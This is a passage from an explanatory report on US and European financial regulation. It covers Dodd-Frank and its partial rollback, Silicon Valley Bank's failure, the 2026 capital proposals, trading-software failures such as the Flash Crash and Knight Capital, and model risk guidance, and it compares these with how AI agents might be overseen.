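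Her best evidence that the act aimed at the wrong targets is what it left out and what it included. It did little about runs on "shadow banks", which lend like banks without being regulated as banks, or about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that guaranteed many of the mortgages. But it required manufacturers to disclose whether they used minerals from central African war zones, which had nothing to do with the financial crisis. Industry estimates put the cost of that rule at $9 billion to $16 billion.

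The rule on mortgage securities shows how hard it can be to tell overshoot from capture. Dodd-Frank requires firms that package mortgages into securities to keep 5 per cent of the risk, unless the mortgages meet a safety standard. In 2011 regulators proposed that this standard include a 20 per cent down payment, but the final rule of 2014 required no down payment. The change seems to have helped the housing industry, though Romano notes that consumer groups and community activists had lobbied for it too. The lobbying may also have weakened a bad rule. Romano doubts that the 5 per cent requirement made sense, because banks had kept plenty of mortgage risk before 2008 and it helped to bring them down.

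Bankers' pay is a stronger case for capture. Section 956 required regulators to prohibit bonuses that encourage reckless risks. In Coffee's account, regulators proposed rules in 2011 that would have made the largest banks hold back at least half of senior executives' bonuses for several years. Each bank's board could largely decide which other employees the rules covered, so it could leave out its star traders. The industry resisted even these rules, and regulators never adopted them. They circulated a new version in 2016 and dropped it after the change of president. Coffee considers this the reform's most important defeat. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, Congress had stated a public interest, policy had moved away from it, and the industry had plainly wanted that. The cause remains uncertain, because six agencies had to agree on the text and that alone can delay a rule for years.

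### The Volcker rule

The Volcker rule bars banks from proprietary trading, or betting on securities for their own profit, and restricts their investments in hedge funds. It is meant to keep government-insured deposits from funding speculation. But banks also buy securities to sell to customers, which can look identical to proprietary trading on the day of the purchase. Regulators therefore presumed that any position held for less than 60 days was proprietary unless the bank could show otherwise, and they exempted hedging, underwriting and serving customers. The rule took effect in July 2015.

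Coffee defends the Volcker Rule while conceding that proprietary trading did not cause the 2008 crisis. He argues that crashes have unexpected causes, so it makes sense to limit the risks banks can take. Romano sees the rule as a typical ready-made proposal that Congress adopted because a crisis had made it possible. There is evidence that the rule did some harm. Bao, O'Hara and Zhou (2018) found in *The Volcker Rule and Corporate Bond Market Making in Times of Stress* that downgraded bonds were harder to trade once the rule was in force, because the dealers it covered had become less willing to buy them.

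In 2018, Congress exempted most banks with less than $10 billion of assets from the Volcker Rule, which bans banks from trading for their own profit. Regulators dropped the presumption that positions held for less than 60 days fell under the ban in 2019 and eased the limits on fund investments in 2020, but they kept the core ban. The original rule probably went somewhat too far, but nobody has measured how much risk it removed, so we don't know whether it did more good than harm.

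### The groups that stayed

Coffee's theory predicts that scattered interests lose once public anger fades. Ziegler and Woolley (2016), in *After Dodd-Frank*, found that small advocacy groups did much better than the theory predicts while regulators wrote the rules on derivatives and on risks to the financial system as a whole. One of these groups, Better Markets, was founded after the crisis to argue for the public interest in financial rules. The groups kept the issues in public view, developed their own analysis, supplied technical expertise and joined others in what Ziegler and Woolley call a "stability alliance". According to the paper, this alliance had "so far" stopped the industry from dominating regulation as it had after earlier reforms.

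*The Power of Weak Interests in Financial Reforms* describes a similar success before the act passed, when a coalition of consumer and civil society groups overcame industry opposition and won the creation of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But Donald Trump's first choice to run the bureau, Mick Mulvaney, had once called it a "sick, sad joke", and in 2025 Congress nearly halved the ceiling on its funding.

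Ziegler and Woolley's article appeared in 2016, when the government was still broadly sympathetic to the reform. The later retreat suggests that expert advocates can hold off an industry while officials are willing to listen, but have much less influence once elections bring in officials who are not. Officials' own views probably matter in other ways too. *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation* (James, 2022) compares the rules for banks and asset managers between 2008 and 2018, and attributes the difference in strictness to regulators' ideas about their role and their concern for their reputations.

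### The 2018 threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank applied stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion of assets. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, though it let the Fed apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion where the Fed saw a need. The change freed about two dozen banks from automatic coverage. In 2019 the Fed adopted a "tailoring" rule that set lighter requirements for the smaller banks under stricter supervision.

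Almost everyone agreed that the $50 billion threshold was too low, and the law passed with votes from both parties. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators Dodd-Frank is named after, had supported a higher figure. By then he sat on the board of Signature Bank, which benefited from the change and failed in 2023. Coffee warned in 2018 that $250 billion might be too high, citing Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the 2008 crisis, which would have fallen between the two thresholds.

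Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), with about $210 billion of assets, also fell between the two thresholds. Its chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Its deposits came largely from venture-backed technology companies, and 94 per cent of them were uninsured (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). In March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities. Customers withdrew about $40 billion in a day, and SVB expected them to withdraw $100 billion more the next day, according to a letter from senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Regulators closed the bank on 10 March, and the government protected all its depositors.

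Investigators have disagreed about how far the rollback was to blame. In April 2023 the Fed published its own review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review found "a textbook case of mismanagement" at SVB (Zahn 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*), but it also blamed the Fed. It concluded that recent policy changes had impeded supervision by "reducing standards, increasing complexity, and promoting a less assertive supervisory approach" (quoted in Banking Exchange, *Fed Lists Supervisory Failings in SVB Collapse*). Supervisors had noticed many of the problems. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

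Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned a new review from the consulting firm Starling and announced its first results in September 2026 in her *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (2026). According to Once's summary, the review found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, but failed to act because of a long-standing culture in which doing nothing felt safer than making a mistake. It also found that the 2018 law did not cause the delay.

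Both officials had their own records to defend, since Barr had run supervision for the eight months before SVB failed and Bowman had voted for the 2019 rule. Senators complained in a June letter, also published by the Senate Banking Committee, that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the architect of that rule. The Fed had not released the full Starling report when Bowman spoke. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so they may contain little new evidence. *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* (Appel, 2026) replied that decisions by the Fed's board had made the failure possible.

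The two reviews conflict less than the argument around them suggests. Bowman's conclusion is about why supervisors were slow, which is a separate question from whether weaker rules let SVB take more risk. On that question, the 2023 review found that the rules in force before 2019 would have required SVB to hold more cash and easily sold assets against a run, and that SVB would have fallen about 9 per cent short of that requirement in December 2022. SVB would also have become subject years earlier to the Fed's stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession.

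The old rules might not have saved SVB. The Fed's 2022 stress scenario assumed very low short-term interest rates, the opposite of SVB's problem, and no ordinary stock of cash would have met withdrawals of $140 billion in two days. *Failure of SVB Oversight* (Rosengren and Comati, 2026) offers another explanation that fits much of the evidence. It finds that SVB's risk management had long been poor, and that American supervisors tend to act firmly only when risks have turned into losses. The 2018 change therefore probably made the failure somewhat more likely without being its main cause. The original $50 billion threshold was too low, and the increase to $250 billion seems to have gone too far. The industry lobbied for the change, but the wide agreement that $50 billion was too low makes capture hard to prove for anything beyond the choice of $250 billion.

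### Bank capital in 2026

Congress passed no major law after SVB. Regulators instead proposed rules in 2023 that would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16 per cent. Capital is the money from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The banks campaigned fiercely against the plan. Regulators adopted neither it nor a 2024 revision, which would have raised requirements for the largest banks by 9 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

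In March 2026 US regulators proposed lowering banks' capital requirements. The expected reductions are 4.8 per cent for the biggest banks, 5.2 per cent for midsize banks and 7.8 per cent for smaller ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026). In September the Fed voted 6–1 to change its stress tests as well. It will average each bank's results over two years and ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected a final vote on the capital rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

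The size thresholds may also rise again. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that banks want regulators to tie the thresholds to economic growth. The argument for this is that a fixed dollar threshold catches banks that are smaller and smaller relative to the economy as it grows, though critics can reply that a bank with $250 billion of deposits to lose does not become safer when other banks grow.

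Regulators defended the proposals in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), saying that ten years of experience had revealed overlapping requirements and that banks would still have far more capital than before 2008. Barr, who remained on the Fed's board, called significant reductions "unnecessary and unwise". Jeremy Kress, a former Fed lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that the estimates were "just an opening bid", because banks would rearrange their assets to reduce the requirements further.

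Research has not settled how much capital banks should hold. Firestone, Lorenc and Ranish, economists at the Fed, estimated in 2017 that the best ratio of high-quality capital to risk-weighted assets was between 13 and 26 per cent. Large banks were then near the bottom of that range. This slightly favours the critics, because a cut from there is more likely to be a mistake than a rise, but the range is very wide.

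One part of the package does respond to SVB. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would require banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion of assets to count most unrealised gains and losses on certain securities in their capital, phased in over five years. A government simply giving the industry what it wanted would have had little reason to include this. But the change would cover only securities that a bank has classed as available for sale. At the end of 2022 SVB had about $2.5 billion of unrealised losses on those, and the new rule would have left out about $15 billion more on bonds that SVB had said it would hold until they matured.

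The capital changes are a rollback. Neither side has yet produced the evidence about costs and benefits needed to judge whether they are also regulatory capture. The timing fits Coffee's curve better than Romano's ratchet, because regulators went from proposing a large increase in capital requirements to proposing a cut within three years of one of the largest bank failures in American history.

### The comparison with Europe

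Coffee expected the European Union, which no single party controls, to keep its reforms longer than the United States would. In 2018 he noted that European authorities were planning more enforcement, partly because Russian and other criminals had used European banks to launder money.

Bankers' pay offers a rough test. American regulators failed to adopt any rule under section 956, while the EU capped bankers' bonuses from 2014 at one year's salary, or two with shareholders' approval. Britain had to apply the cap as a member, but scrapped it in October 2023, less than four years after leaving, while the EU kept it. Coffee would expect this, because a British government with a majority in Parliament can change the law almost at will. But Britain had opposed the cap from the beginning, so its form of government only partly explains the repeal.

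Coffee allowed that Europe might be going through the same cycle, only later, and there are some signs that it is. By mid-2025 the European Commission had twice postponed new capital rules for banks' trading, citing fair competition with countries that had not adopted them. Bloomberg Government reported that the American proposals of March 2026 led to calls for the EU to match them. A divided political system may protect a rule from lobbyists at home, but it offers less protection when banks can point to easier rules abroad.

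Because the United States cannot adopt Europe's political structure, Coffee proposes a permanent watchdog for systemic risk. The president would appoint its first members soon after a reform passed, and they would choose their own successors. A compulsory levy on banks would fund it. The watchdog would comment publicly on any change to the rules and might be able to delay one for up to a year. This would give the public's side some of the money and staying power that the industry has. Congress could still abolish the watchdog, and a board that picks its own members might be slow to admit that a rule it was created to protect was a mistake.

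## How did regulators respond when trading software failed?

A faulty trading program can ruin a firm in under an hour without anyone having to approve its trades, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's losses built up for more than a year before its depositors ran. Automated trading is the closest precedent in finance for AI agents because both involve software that takes many actions faster than people can check them. But a trading program can do little except place and cancel orders, and every order passes through a broker or an exchange that can block it. An AI agent may send messages, move money and change other software, and no single company can block all of that.

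### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent. Its largest one-day fall in the crash of 1929 was 12.8 per cent. President Reagan appointed a task force, which concluded the following January that a large trade deficit and a tax proposal had started the decline a few days earlier, and that a technique called portfolio insurance had made it much worse (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988).

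Pension funds and other large investors used portfolio insurance to limit their losses. A computer model calculated how much of a fund should be in shares, and that amount fell as share prices fell. The fund then reduced its exposure, usually by selling stock index futures, which are contracts whose value follows an index of shares. This can work for one fund, but when many funds do it, their sales push prices down further and trigger more sales. Other traders spread the fall from futures to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling the shares.

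On 19 October three portfolio insurers sold almost $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. The task force thought an "illusion of liquidity" had misled such investors. Each had assumed it could always find buyers, until "everyone showed up on the same side of the market at once".

The insurers ran their models only from time to time and traded in batches, so the software was not yet acting alone. The danger came from many investors following similar rules. How much damage they did is disputed. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes this "cascade theory" as perhaps the most widely held explanation of the crash. But share prices fell that month in all 23 national markets that the economist Richard Roll compared. The American fall was among the smallest, even though few of the other countries used portfolio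 insurance much.

The task force recommended circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically after a large fall in prices. American exchanges adopted them in October 1988, a year after the crash. At first, trading halted for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, which was about 12 per cent at the time. Like Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold, the fixed number became stricter as the market grew. Exchanges raised it, but the Dow closed only 7 per cent down on the day the circuit breakers first halted trading, in October 1997. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year. Falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500 now halt trading, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*.

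### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010, computer programs placed most orders in American markets. On the afternoon of 6 May, the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points and largely recovered within minutes, ending the day 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their full report on the crash on 30 September.

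Investors were already nervous that day about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, worth more than $4 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the company's program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

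High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon resold them, largely to one another. This trading increased the volume without adding lasting buyers, and the company's program sold faster because its pace was tied to volume. The program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

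At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an expert committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

Individual shares had no such pause. Many firms had switched off their programs because prices were moving so strangely, which left few buyers. Some orders were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers posted only because exchanges required them to quote something. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports trades at a penny and at $100,000. More than 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 per cent of their earlier value, and exchanges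 later cancelled over 20,000 of the most extreme trades. The circuit breakers of 1988 did not help because they then required a 10 per cent fall, which the Dow never quite reached.

The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton thought there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, accusing him of placing huge E-Mini orders that he never meant to fill, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing such fake orders, though researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. The official report had not mentioned him, so regulators wrote most of their new rules without a full account of the cause. This mattered less for trading pauses than it might have for other rules, because a pause works the same way whatever started the fall.

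### From five weeks to fourteen years

The first new rule, the single-stock pause, stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told the Senate banking committee on 20 May that the agency was already designing it with the exchanges. The SEC approved it on 10 June, five weeks after the crash. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* reported that exchanges also proposed clearer rules on when they would cancel trades. The SEC banned stub quotes in November.

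The pause began only after a trade at a bad price, so a single mistaken trade could halt trading in a share that was otherwise trading normally. From April 2013 exchanges replaced the pause with price bands, which prevent such trades. For most of the day, a large company's shares can trade only within 5 per cent of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

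The consolidated audit trail took much longer. Regulators had needed almost five months to reconstruct the crash, partly because each market kept its own records. On 26 May 2010 the SEC proposed a single record of every order and trade in American shares and options. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for the system in 2016, and the exchanges reported it complete in July 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

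The audit trail also became more expensive than the SEC expected in 2016, when it estimated running costs of about $56 million a year. The budget for 2025 was initially over $248 million. Much of the increase came from growth in trading. The system was planned for about 15 trillion records a year but took in 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC and the exchanges have since cut the budget to about $156 million for 2026. After complaints about privacy, they also removed names, addresses and other personal details, so investigators still rely on older systems to identify customers.

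In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. Congress would pay for it from the federal budget, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, had asked for both changes in June (*It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*). Firms would still report largely the same data, so the proposal is not yet a rollback. But Congress would have to renew the money every year, so the audit trail could lose funding more easily than it can now, when the industry has to pay for it.

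### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

The old code, called Power Peg, was part of a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A counter made Power Peg stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

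In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July they installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. On the morning of 1 August events followed in this order:

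- At 8:01 a.m. Knight's system began to send staff automatic emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- At 9:30 the market opened. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders to exchanges after it had filled the customers' orders.
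- Senior staff soon saw a huge position growing in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, ran late when trading was heavy and could not block orders.
- Technicians looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.
- At about 10:15, some 45 minutes after the opening, Knight stopped the orders.

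By then 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A group of investors rescued it within a week.

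The reforms of 2010 gave little protection when Knight's system failed. The single-stock pauses did not apply in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, which were a third of the time Knight's system was out of control. The clearer rules on cancelling trades hurt Knight because they let exchanges cancel its trades in only six stocks.

### Why the Market Access Rule did not prevent the loss

A rule against this kind of accident, the SEC's Market Access Rule, was already in force. The SEC had proposed it in January 2010, four months before the Flash Crash, and adopted it that November. It was a ready-made proposal of the kind Kingdon describes, and it suited the problem well.

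The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. They must have controls that automatically block orders that would put the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit, as well as orders that look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must describe these controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Most of these duties took effect in July 2011, and the rest that November.

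Knight did not comply. Its compliance department listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not ask what would happen if the program that sent the orders went wrong. No automatic control stopped orders when the whole firm reached its financial limit. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after staff left test data in a live system. It fixed that fault but did not check whether other systems could fail in a similar way. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and nobody noticed the mistake in the wording.

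The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident. An automatic limit on the whole firm's positions would probably have made the loss far smaller. So the rule required the right control, but it left each firm to decide what was "reasonably designed" and to certify itself, and no outsider had to test the controls. In October 2013 Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC (2013)). The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what the accident had already cost Knight, so it can't have given the firm much more reason to be careful.

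### Regulation SCI

Exchanges also had failures in 2012. A software fault forced BATS, an exchange company, to abandon the sale of its own shares in March, and Nasdaq mishandled Facebook's first day of trading in May. After these failures and Knight's, the SEC proposed Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI, in March 2013 and adopted it in November 2014.

Regulation SCI requires exchanges, clearing houses and the larger alternative trading venues to test their systems, keep backups, review their technology every year and tell the SEC promptly about serious faults. It replaced a voluntary inspection programme that the SEC set up after the crash of 1987, so supervisory guidance took about 25 years to become a binding rule.

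The regulation did not cover brokers such as Knight, even though Knight's accident had helped to prompt it. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in 2025 under new leadership. The regulation has not ended failures at exchanges either. In January 2023 staff at the New York Stock Exchange left a backup system running by mistake, and many shares started trading without the usual opening auction, some at prices that were far off.

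### Regulation AT

The CFTC responded more slowly. In 2015, after a long consultation, its commissioners voted unanimously to propose Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. The proposal would have required trading firms, their brokers and the futures exchanges to check orders against set limits, and some trading firms to register with the CFTC for the first time. The most controversial part would have required firms to store their source code, the written instructions that make up a program, and show it to the CFTC on request, without a subpoena (Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*).

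The industry objected strongly to Regulation AT. The CFTC received 54 comment letters, and then 19 more, all of which expressed concern. In 2016 it proposed a revised version that reduced the three layers of checks to two and required the commissioners' approval before staff could demand source code. Firms still objected, and the CFTC did not advance the proposal after the 2016 election. It withdrew the proposal in June 2020 by a vote of three to two.

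In its place the CFTC proposed three principles, which it adopted that December. Futures exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading. They must also apply risk controls to every electronic order and report significant disruptions to the CFTC. The principles impose no direct duties on trading firms.

The commissioners' statements in the Federal Register (2020) show that they disagreed about withdrawing Regulation AT. Heath Tarbert, the chairman, voted to withdraw it, arguing that a fixed list of controls from 2015 would soon be out of date and that exchanges understand their own risks best. Brian Quintenz also voted to withdraw it and called the demand for source code "likely unconstitutional". Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz voted against withdrawal. Berkovitz conceded that parts of Regulation AT "may have been a bridge too far" but thought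 the rest worth keeping. Behnam argued that the new principles required exchanges to do nothing new. Quintenz agreed, writing that the proposal "merely codifies the existing market practice", but he considered this a strength.

Dropping the source-code requirement seems to have corrected a mistake. The code is a trading firm's most valuable secret, and a leak could destroy its business. The CFTC can still get the code with a subpoena. Reading the code in advance might not have revealed Knight's fault, since the immediate problem was that one server was running the wrong version.

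The case for dropping the order limits is much weaker. Knight's accident had shown why a trading firm needs them, and the source-code requirement's unpopularity was no reason to drop them. This part of the withdrawal meets some of Carpenter and Moss's conditions for capture. The CFTC had unanimously stated a public interest, its policy then moved towards the industry, and the industry had openly asked for the change. The industry's association wrote that the replacement was "based on extensive discussions with FIA members and other market participants" (FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020)).

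But it is hard to show that lobbying was the cause. The new majority favoured broad principles anyway, and Better Markets, the advocacy group that had fought to keep Dodd-Frank strong, also criticised Regulation AT for not being specific enough. Behnam, who had voted to keep Regulation AT, led the CFTC for four years from 2021 and did not bring it back.

It is also unclear whether the public lost much from the withdrawal. Behnam's main recent example was a surge in the autumn of 2019, when data traffic in one interest-rate futures market reportedly grew tenfold. The exchange responded by raising its penalties and cutting off repeat offenders. Behnam thought a rule could have prevented the surge, but he cited no serious loss from it. On this evidence, the withdrawal was a correction as far as source code was concerned, and possibly a case of weak capture on the rest of the proposal.

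### Europe's testing rules and kill switches

The European Union adopted much of what the CFTC gave up. Its second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which has applied since January 2018, requires high-frequency trading firms to have a licence. A firm that trades by algorithm must test its programs away from the live market, introduce them in a controlled way, and limit the price, size and number of its orders. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must check every year that its systems could handle twice their recent peak in message traffic. Regulators can ask how an algorithm works and what controls it has, but firms do not routinely have to hand over source code.

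MiFID II also requires kill switches, which are controls that stop an automated system immediately. A trading firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at every exchange at once, and exchanges must be able to cancel a firm's orders too. A kill switch might have saved Knight a great deal of money, but only if someone had been ready to use it. The SEC found that Knight's technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and they spent most of the 45 minutes trying to repair it. Since MiFID II, some governments have proposed kill switches for AI.

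Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, and an accident in London shows that they can limit a trading error without fully preventing it. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion by mistake. The trader dismissed a pop-up window with hundreds of warnings. The bank's controls then blocked $255 billion of the order and passed the rest to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and the main Swedish share index briefly fell by about 8 per cent. A firm limit on the order's total value would have blocked all of it. British regulators fined Citigroup almost £62 million in 2024.

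These rules came more than seven years after the Flash Crash, and the EU kept them when it revised the directive in 2024. That fits Coffee's expectation that Europe is slow both to adopt reforms and to weaken them.

### Which measures lasted, and do they work?

Some measures took effect quickly because exchanges could write them into their own rulebooks and run them on systems they already had. The audit trail took longer because competing exchanges had to build it together and agree on who would pay.

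Circuit breakers have lasted since 1988, and the SEC made the price bands permanent in 2019. The Market Access Rule is also still in force. Trading firms have their own reasons to want these rules, which may explain why the rules have lasted when Coffee's theory would suggest that they weaken as public anger fades. Halts protect firms from sudden losses, and a broker benefits when its rivals' software cannot flood the market with mistaken orders. The industry fought harder against the audit trail's costs and against Regulation AT, which required more of individual firms and benefited them less.

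Good evidence suggests that a short pause can stop a price fall caused by trading itself, as the five-second halt of 2010 seems to have done. The evidence is less clear on whether longer halts help when investors are reacting to real bad news. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, circuit breakers stopped American trading on four days. Markets reopened in good order each time, but nobody knows what would have happened without the halts.

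A badly designed halt can do harm. In January 2016 China introduced circuit breakers that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The two limits were so close that investors rushed to sell before the second one. Trading closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the system. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) uses a formal model to show how this can happen, with prices becoming more volatile as they near the limit. Price bands have also caused problems. On 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in funds that hold many shares, and the pauses made those funds harder to price.

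There is less evidence that controls inside firms work. In August 2013, a year after Knight's accident, faulty software at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges. The Market Access Rule did not prevent this, and Goldman lost only about $38 million largely because the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades. Brokers do not publish how often their controls block faulty orders, so the public record leaves out most of the controls' successes.

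## What did model risk guidance require of banks, and why does it now leave out AI agents?

The rules on trading software mostly limit the orders a program can send to an exchange. American bank supervisors have broader guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. The guidance applies to the models that banks use to approve loans, price securities, detect fraud and estimate their own losses. For fifteen years it was probably the closest thing in American finance to a general standard for AI, but in April 2026 the supervisors rewrote it and left out AI agents.

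### Guidance without a disaster

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on checking models in general in May 2000. The second bulletin, *Risk Modeling* (2000), mentions no famous failure. The OCC wrote that it had seen several banks suffer serious harm because they relied on wrong estimates or read too much into a model's results, and that many more had escaped large losses only by luck. Supervisors hear about such cases because they inspect banks in private, so they could write guidance without waiting for a first major incident or for Congress.

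The bulletin described three checks. Someone who did not build the model should review its logic, and the bank should compare its results with those of other models and, later, with what happened. For a simple model, the OCC suggested having someone build a second copy independently, because two people are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. The OCC also said that models bought from a vendor need checking, despite a common belief that their success in the market makes it unnecessary. Banks that did check them often found significant errors.

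The OCC also worried about changes to models already in use. It warned that these changes can "help evade risk limits or disguise losses", because a small change to one assumption can make a risky position look safe, and senior managers are unlikely to notice. It therefore recommended independent review of every change.

On 4 April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced the bulletin with 21 pages of joint guidance, which the Fed numbered SR 11-7. They cited experience "over the past several years", a period that included the 2008 crisis, but blamed no particular failure. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

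### What SR 11-7 expected of banks

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into numerical estimates. An example is a program that estimates how many mortgage borrowers will default. The inputs can be partly or wholly expert judgement, but the output must be quantitative.

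Under SR 11-7, model risk comes mainly from errors in a model's theory, data or code, or from a bank using a sound model in the wrong way. For example, a mortgage model built on data from years of rising house prices may fail when prices fall, even if its code is correct.

The main safeguard is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. According to the guidance, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a reviewer lacks the right incentive if their bonus depends on the model's approval, and lacks influence if traders can ignore them.

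The agencies also expected each bank to keep an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. The inventory was supposed to record each model's purpose, any limits on its use, its data sources, who was responsible for it and when it was last validated. One purpose was to reveal risks that several models share, such as reliance on the same assumption.

Validation, the process of checking that a model works as intended, had three parts:

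- Conceptual soundness. Reviewers examine the theory, data and assumptions and compare them with alternatives. They also vary the inputs. If a tiny rise in assumed unemployment doubles the predicted mortgage defaults, the model may be unstable.
- Ongoing monitoring. Staff check that the data and code are still correct and compare the results with those of another model. They also track how often people overrule the model. If loan officers keep overruling it and turn out to be right, it probably needs revision.
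- Outcomes analysis. The bank compares predictions with results. In back-testing, one form of this, it uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model. If the model predicted that 2 per cent of borrowers would default and 5 per cent did, the bank has to work out whether that was chance or a fault.

The agencies expected banks to review each model at least once a year. A bank could use a model before it had the data to validate it, but the agencies expected the bank to record the gap, tell senior managers and compensate with other controls.

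Although SR 11-7 was only guidance, it had considerable influence in practice. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, attributes substantial compliance spending to SR 11-7. It adds that, according to industry and the OCC, examiners and banks came to apply the guidance more rigidly than the agencies intended, especially at small banks.

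### The London Whale

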